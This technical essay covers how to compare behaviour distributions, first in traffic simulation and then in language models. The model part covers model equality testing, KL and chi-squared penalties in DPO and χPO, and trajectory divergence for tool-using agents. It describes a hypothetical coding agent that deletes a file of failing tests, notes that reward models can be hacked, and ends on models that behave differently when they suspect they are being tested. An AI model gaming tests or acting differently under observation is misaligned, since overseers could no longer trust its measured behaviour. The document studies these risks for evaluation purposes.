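Cornelisse's *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy* tests how the score responds to collisions by adding artificial ones to copies of recorded driving. One collision in each of the 32 futures lowered the score from 0.82 to 0.57. A collision at every time step of a single future hardly changed it, because the score depends only on whether each future contains a collision.

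### One recording per scene

In principle, the organisers would compare the distribution of simulated futures with the distribution of real ones. But they have only one real future for each scene, and the way they average over scenes affects which simulator does best. Suppose each scene has one car, one car in 100 crashes, and nothing in the first second reveals which. For collisions, the likelihood is simply the share of simulated futures that agree with the recording. Leaving aside the small count added to each bin, the average likelihoods are:

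- For a simulator whose cars crash in 1% of futures: $0.99\times0.99 + 0.01\times0.01 = 0.980$
- For a simulator whose cars never crash: $0.99\times1 + 0.01\times0 = 0.990$

The simulator with the wrong crash rate gets the higher score. At a weight of 25%, its advantage is about 0.0025, more than half the gap between the first and last of the eight leading methods. If the organisers averaged the logarithms of the likelihoods instead, a simulator with the true crash rate would score highest.

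For longer simulations, *Long-term Traffic Simulation via Structured Autoregressive Modeling* (2026) instead compares the simulated traffic with a group of recorded scenes. For collisions and road departures, it averages the likelihood with a Jensen–Shannon divergence between the simulated and recorded distributions. The paper reports that this tracked realism better.

The recordings contain too few real crashes to check the crash rate. The test scenes amount to about 99 hours of traffic, and Montali and colleagues acknowledge that the data has few examples of rare events. With only 32 futures per scene, the lowest nonzero crash rate that can be measured for a road user is about 3%. A realistic rate of serious crashes is far below what this comparison can detect, as is the rate of a harmful act that happens once in 10,000 episodes.

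### Copying the errors in the record

Cornelisse checked 5,000 training scenes and found that 4.2% of the recorded paths contained a collision and 16.3% left the road. She concludes that the collisions are almost certainly labelling errors, since the dataset records ordinary driving. She then scored two imaginary drivers. One copied the recordings exactly and scored 0.82. The other followed the same paths, but with all its collision and road-departure indicators set to "no", and scored 0.72, which would have placed it 35th out of 36 on the leaderboard.

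The simulators seem to have learned to reproduce these events. SMART-R1's average likelihood for road departures is 0.955. If 16% of the recorded road users in the test scenes also leave the road, a simulator that always stayed on it could not score above about 0.84 on this feature. SMART-R1 must therefore leave the road in many of the same scenes where recorded road users do, probably because the first second often shows a car already beyond the mapped edge.

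This makes the gains from training on the score harder to interpret. About three fifths of SMART-R1's improvement over imitation came from the road-departure feature, which Pei and colleagues describe as a gain in safety. But a higher likelihood means closer agreement with the recording, which the simulator can achieve either by staying on the road when the real car did or by leaving it when the real car left. Ahmadi and colleagues' experiment also suggests that a higher score need not mean safer driving, since a reward for avoiding collisions and road departures lowered the score, mostly through the features that depend on the map.

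### Realism as the aim

The organisers can reply that their aim is realism, not safety. Montali and colleagues say that the objectives of driving software are safety, comfort and progress, while the objective of simulated traffic is to match the real distribution. Some real drivers are distracted, and a self-driving car tested only among perfect drivers would look safer than it is. On this view, a simulated driver should copy bad drivers, even though doing so was a fault in an imitation learner.

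I think this reply justifies including real crashes but not labelling errors, because a simulator is neither safe nor realistic when it reproduces a collision that never happened. The reply also doesn't explain the weights. Montali and colleagues gave collisions and road departures extra weight "in the interest of promoting safety", and the two features now make up half the total. Raising the score for either by 0.01 counts as much as raising the score for speed by 0.05. The recordings don't determine this ratio, so the organisers had to judge what matters, as a designer does when writing a reward function.

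People who evaluate driving software usually state such judgements openly. nuPlan, another driving benchmark, relies mainly on thresholds and safety checks, according to *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026). But hand-written rewards need care. GIGAFLOW, which learned to drive without human data, needed nine separately tuned reward terms. Montali and colleagues point out that cars can avoid all collisions by never moving. Similarly, when Lu and colleagues steered an early version of their simulator towards lower speeds, 76% of the road users stalled. Comparing simulated speeds with recorded traffic exposes this kind of failure at once.

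Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) measured both realism and collisions in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*. They trained each driving agent among copies of itself, with a reward of 1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. Some agents also had a KL penalty that kept their actions close to those of a model trained to imitate 30 minutes of human driving. The table compares these agents with a version of SMART trained on 52 days of human driving. At-fault collisions are those the agent caused while driving among replayed human traffic.

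| Agent | Realism score | At-fault collisions | Collisions among copies of itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 0.680 | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Reward and 30 minutes of human driving | 0.725 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| SMART | 0.755 | 1.6% | 6.1% |

SMART was the most realistic by the challenge's score, but it caused more than twice as many collisions as the agent trained with 30 minutes of human data, so choosing by realism alone would have favoured the less safe agent. Still, adding the human data made the reward-trained agents both more realistic and safer. Agents trained on the reward alone drove fast and squeezed through narrow gaps, which the reward discouraged only when they hit something. In 23% of their at-fault collisions, the impact changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, compared with 2% for agents regularised with human data.

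Some researchers now report realism and safety measures separately. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) gives the realism score alongside rates of collisions, road departures and traffic violations for all moving road users. *Optimization-Guided Diffusion for Interactive Scene Generation* (2025) uses the share of valid scenes as its main measure, because its method suppresses collisions and the realism score can penalise that. Cornelisse proposes treating collisions and road departures as hard limits in ordinary driving, and comparing behaviour with people's only within those limits.

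## Comparing the output distributions of language models

A language model can answer the same prompt thousands of times, whereas traffic researchers have only one recorded future for each scene. Anyone with access to two models can therefore compare their distributions of replies directly. Whether this also compares their occupancies depends on whether a model's replies affect what it responds to next.

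### What occupancy means for text

In the simplest case, the state is the prompt, the action is the whole reply, and the episode ends there. The occupancy of a prompt-reply pair is the probability of receiving the prompt times the probability of giving that reply to it. If two models receive the same prompts, the prompt probability cancels when we divide one model's occupancy by the other's. Laidlaw and colleagues use this to prove that any f-divergence between the two occupancies equals the same divergence between the models' reply distributions, averaged over prompts.

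A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. We can also treat each token as an action and the text so far as the state. Only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text, so the KL divergence between occupancies is the discounted sum of the KL divergences between token choices, as Laidlaw and colleagues show. This doesn't hold for chi-squared divergence. Suppose a reply has 500 tokens, chosen independently, and the chi-squared divergence between the two models is 0.01 for each token. The per-token divergences add up to 5, but the divergence between whole replies is $1.01^{500}-1$, or about 144.

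When a model uses tools, comparing its choices at each step can give a different result from comparing the states it reaches, because small differences in its actions can accumulate, as they did for the insulin controller. Suppose a coding agent takes 50 steps, and at each step it may delete a file of failing tests. The original model does so with a probability of 0.1% per step, and a newly trained version with a probability of 1%. The KL divergence from the new model's choices to the original's is only 0.014 per step. By the end, the new model has deleted the file in 39% of its runs and the original in 5%, and the KL divergence between the distributions of final states is 0.55.

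### Testing which model a service runs

Many companies sell access to openly published models, such as Meta's Llama models. A company may store the model's weights at lower precision to save money, which is called quantisation, or add a hidden watermark to the text, without telling its customers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, use MMD to detect such changes from the replies alone:

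1. Choose a set of prompts. Their main set asks the model to continue 25 short passages from Wikipedia in five languages.
2. Collect an average of 10 replies per prompt from the published model, and the same number from the service.
3. Compute the MMD between the two samples.
4. Compute the MMD many times between pairs of samples from the published model, to find out how large it gets by chance. Report a difference if the service's MMD is larger than 95% of these.

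The kernel compares only replies to the same prompt. It counts the positions at which two replies have the same token:

$$k(y,y')=\sum_{i=1}^{L}\mathbf{1}\{y_i=y'_i\}.$$

For example, "the cat sat" and "the dog sat" have a similarity of 2 because they match in two positions. A kernel that counted only identical replies could in theory detect any difference, but 10 long replies to a prompt may contain no duplicates. Counting matches by position lets the test use partial similarities between replies when the sample is small.

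It also hides differences in how models combine tokens, because the resulting MMD depends only on how often each token appears at each position. Suppose a prompt asks for a safety instruction. One model writes "power on: wait" half the time and "power off: proceed" the other half. Another writes "power on: proceed" and "power off: wait" equally often. At each position, the two models produce each word with the same frequency, so the MMD between them is zero even though the second model's instructions are dangerous.

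In simulations, the test's chance of detecting a change depended on what had changed:

| Change to the model | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| Lower precision or a watermark | 77.4% (median) |
| One round of further training on 1,000 examples | Over 50% |
| Replacement by a model, unless both are Llama models | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B replaced by the larger 70B version | 75% |

The test was much weaker when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit precision.

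Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints in the summer of 2024, each a Llama model offered by a particular company. They counted an endpoint as different only if its replies differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions of the published model. By this standard, 11 of the 31 were different. Each test cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B had a squared MMD of 0.03 from the published model, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo had from Llama 3 8B.

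A later study, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), had less success with the test. For smaller models, the chance of detecting quantisation stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, the rate of false alarms. The study also found large distances between copies of the same model, apparently because of differences in the software that ran them. A service can therefore fail the test without having replaced or retrained the model.

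### What a difference means for alignment

A failed test shows that a service's replies have a different distribution, but not that they are worse. When Gao and colleagues trained a model further on computer code, the test detected the change even in its continuations of Wikipedia passages. On a set of programming problems, differences in MMD explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences. Two versions of Llama 3.1 8B were a large distance apart, although both solved fewer than 10% of the problems. One version wrote incorrect code and the other wrote nonsense.

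The result is still useful to someone who has already checked the published model for safety, because those checks may not apply to what customers receive from a service that fails the test. Passing is only limited evidence that a service is safe. A typical test uses 250 replies, and a harmful reply that occurs once in 10,000 has only a 2.5% chance of appearing among them. A service that faithfully copies a harmful model would also pass.

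### Turning a reward into a target distribution

Developers often train a language model to maximize the score from a reward model, which predicts how people would rate a reply, minus a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model. The best possible policy for this objective has an exact formula.

For a single prompt, let $\pi_0$ be the starting model's distribution over replies, $r(y)$ the reward for reply $y$, and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty. The aim is to choose $\pi$ to maximise

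$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

The derivation has three steps:

1. Write the reward as $r(y)=\beta\ln e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and combine the two sums into $-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\dfrac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$.
2. The denominator is not a probability distribution, because it doesn't add up to 1. Let $Z$ be its sum over all replies, and define
$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$
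3. The objective is now $\beta\ln Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. Only the second term depends on $\pi$, and it is largest when $\pi=\pi^*$.

Maximising the reward with a KL penalty is the same as minimising the reverse KL divergence to a target distribution, $\pi^*$. The target is the starting distribution with each reply made more or less likely according to its reward. The training is therefore a form of imitation learning in which the expert, $\pi^*$, is calculated from the reward and the starting distribution rather than recorded from demonstrations.

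The formula also works backwards. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, give the identity

$$r(y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)}+\text{a constant for each prompt}.$$

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, and training made one reply 20 times as likely while leaving another's probability unchanged. The first reply's reward must then be higher by $0.1\ln 20$, or about 0.3. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses this identity to train a language model on pairs of replies that people have ranked, without a separate reward model.

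In this setting, comparing two fully trained models' distributions also compares their rewards, if both models started from the same model and were trained with the same penalty. But the recovered reward is the one that training optimised, which may not be the one people intended. If training stopped early or the network could not represent $\pi^*$, the recovered reward may also differ from the optimised one.

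### Chi-squared instead of KL

The exponential in $\pi^*$ can make a very rare reply common. Suppose the starting model gives a meaningless reply 0.1% of the time, and the reward model mistakenly assigns that reply a reward of 1 and every other reply a reward of 0. The table shows how often the best policy gives the meaningless reply under a KL penalty and under a penalty of $\beta$ times half the chi-squared divergence.

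| Penalty weight $\beta$ | KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.20% |
| 0.2 | 12.9% | 0.60% |
| 0.1 | 95.7% | 1.1% |
| 0.05 | Almost 100% | 2.1% |

With rewards between 0 and 1, the chi-squared penalty can multiply a reply's probability by at most $1+1/\beta$. For KL, the limit is $e^{1/\beta}$.

A heavier KL penalty would also make the meaningless reply rare, but it would limit good changes too. Raising $\beta$ to about 0.42 reduces that reply to 1.1%, the same as the chi-squared penalty at 0.1. Suppose that on a second prompt the starting model gives a good reply and a bad one equally often, and the reward model correctly scores them 1 and 0. The KL penalty at 0.42 raises the good reply to 92%, while the chi-squared penalty at 0.1 raises it to 100%. The chi-squared penalty allows large changes among common replies while still limiting how much rare replies can increase, which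 matters because the reward model was trained on little data for them.

Huang and colleagues use this in a method called χPO. It changes one line of DPO, replacing the logarithm of the probability ratio $z$ with $z+\ln z$. This amounts to penalising chi-squared and KL together. They prove that the number of ranked pairs needed to do nearly as well as a chosen policy grows in proportion to 1 plus that policy's chi-squared divergence from the starting model. For DPO, the number can depend on the policy farthest from the starting model, even if that policy is useless. The proof bounds the reward model's error on new replies by its error on the starting model's replies and the chi-squared divergence, much as ORPO's guarantee does in other environments. However, the bound for χPO includes a factor that grows exponentially with the range of rewards, and the best penalty weight depends on quantities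 not known in advance.

Huang and colleagues also trained a model with a billion parameters to write summaries. They had GPT-4o compare the model's summaries with a baseline's, and the table gives the share of comparisons the model won.

| Penalty weight | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
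| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

DPO got much worse with more training or a lighter penalty, while χPO deteriorated much less. But comparing the two at the same penalty weight favours χPO, because it adds a chi-squared term to the KL term, which makes its penalty stronger. At each method's best setting, the difference was smaller than the variation between runs.

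Laidlaw and colleagues got a similar result when they tested a language model. Training with a chi-squared penalty gave a median true reward of 16.94, only slightly above the 16.81 with KL. Training with no penalty gave 9.16. Chi-squared was also more consistent: its standard deviation between runs was 0.07, compared with 0.27 for KL. The researchers did not train directly on the larger reward model that stood in for the true reward, because they found it could be hacked too.

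### Agents that take many steps

A language-model agent that uses tools produces a trajectory, a sequence of actions and the environment's responses. In *Agent Behavior Maps*, Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026) measure the KL divergence between two agents' distributions of whole trajectories. If both agents work in the same environment, the environment's own probabilities cancel, which leaves

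$$\mathrm{KL}(P_i\,\|\,P_j)=\mathbb{E}_i\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_i(\cdot\mid h_t)\,\|\,\pi_j(\cdot\mid h_t)\big),$$

where $h_t$ is everything that has happened before step $t$. The average is over the histories that agent $i$ reaches when it runs. In the example of the deleted file, the new model makes an average of 39.5 choices while the file still exists. Each adds 0.014, for a total of 0.56. This is slightly more than the 0.55 between the final states, because the final state does not record when the file was deleted.

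Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, found a similar build-up of small differences in agents trained by reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps. On a set of command-line tasks, the trained model's actions had an average negative log-probability of 12.2 under the original model, only slightly higher than the 10.3 for the original model's own actions. But the trained model's successful trajectories were far more likely under the trained model than under the original, with a log-ratio of about 228, compared with 26 for the original model's successful trajectories. These figures somewhat exaggerate the contrast between single actions and whole trajectories, because only the log-ratios include the models' written reasoning.

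Comparing actions in the same states also understated the trained agents' ability. Zhu and colleagues put both models in states drawn equally from each model's runs. The trained model chose the better action in only 46.8% of states in a programming task and 42.8% in a grid game, although it succeeded more often over whole runs when given enough steps. In states that followed a deliberately inserted mistake, these figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7%. The trained model was mainly better at recovering from errors, which a comparison with few errors would not have shown.

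Measuring the trajectory divergence directly takes a lot of compute, because every agent has to generate trajectories and every other agent has to score them. Fujikawa and colleagues instead use one fixed set of recorded trajectories. They take the log-probability each agent assigns to every recorded action and subtract that agent's average. If $D$ is the root-mean-square difference between two agents' resulting values and $\bar T$ is the average trajectory length, then $\tfrac12\bar T D^2$ approximates the KL divergence for nearly identical agents.

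They checked this with eight models on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text. The estimates ranked the distances between the 28 pairs of models almost correctly (rank correlation 0.95), but a typical estimate was 7.5 times too large. In a test with 100 models, each model's actions on ALFWorld were more similar to those of its nearest neighbours by this distance than to those of models with similar success rates. This advantage mostly disappeared on three other sets of tasks. The method also requires access to log-probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide, and it cannot detect differences in how models behave in situations missing from the recordings.

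Those situations can make up most of a run. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) stopped a model partway through a programming task and let another model continue. As a control, the original model also continued from that point. The table gives the edit distance between the new actions and the original ones, from 0 (identical) to 1 (entirely different), and the share of the remaining recorded steps that came before the first difference.

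| Change of model | Edit distance, new model | Edit distance, same model | Recorded steps still valid, new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small to large, early | 0.94 | 0.67 | 3% |
| Small to large, late | 0.75 | 0.49 | 34% |
| Large to small, early | 0.90 | 0.23 | 8% |
| Large to small, late | 0.61 | 0.16 | 39% |

After an early change in actions, scoring the new model on the old recording would test it almost entirely on states it wouldn't reach itself. This is consistent with the ALFWorld result, because fixed recordings can rank agents by similarity without predicting what a particular agent will do. Both of Gonuguntla's models solved very few tasks, so the experiment is better evidence about changes in actions than about changes in success.

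The control runs matter as much as the swaps, because without them a tester could mistake variation between runs of the same model for a difference between models. Gonuguntla set the models to choose the most likely token every time, yet the small model's repeated runs still differed greatly, probably because of how the software ran it. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) uses a similar check for Wasserstein-1, dividing the distance between two groups of trajectories by the distance between two samples from the same group. It found a clear separation for 33 of 52 pairs of groups. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) instead uses a classifier to identify which of 14 models is operating a web browser, and reports an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false identifications) of up to 96%.

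### Behaviour in tests and in use

All these methods compare behaviour on prompts and tasks that a tester has chosen. Frontier models in late 2026 often say that they suspect they are being tested, and a model might behave differently when it suspects this. If it matched a trusted model in tests but not in ordinary use, the measured distance would be close to zero, and more test samples would only make that misleading result more precise. Detecting the difference would require recordings from ordinary use, or tests that the model could not distinguish from ordinary use.
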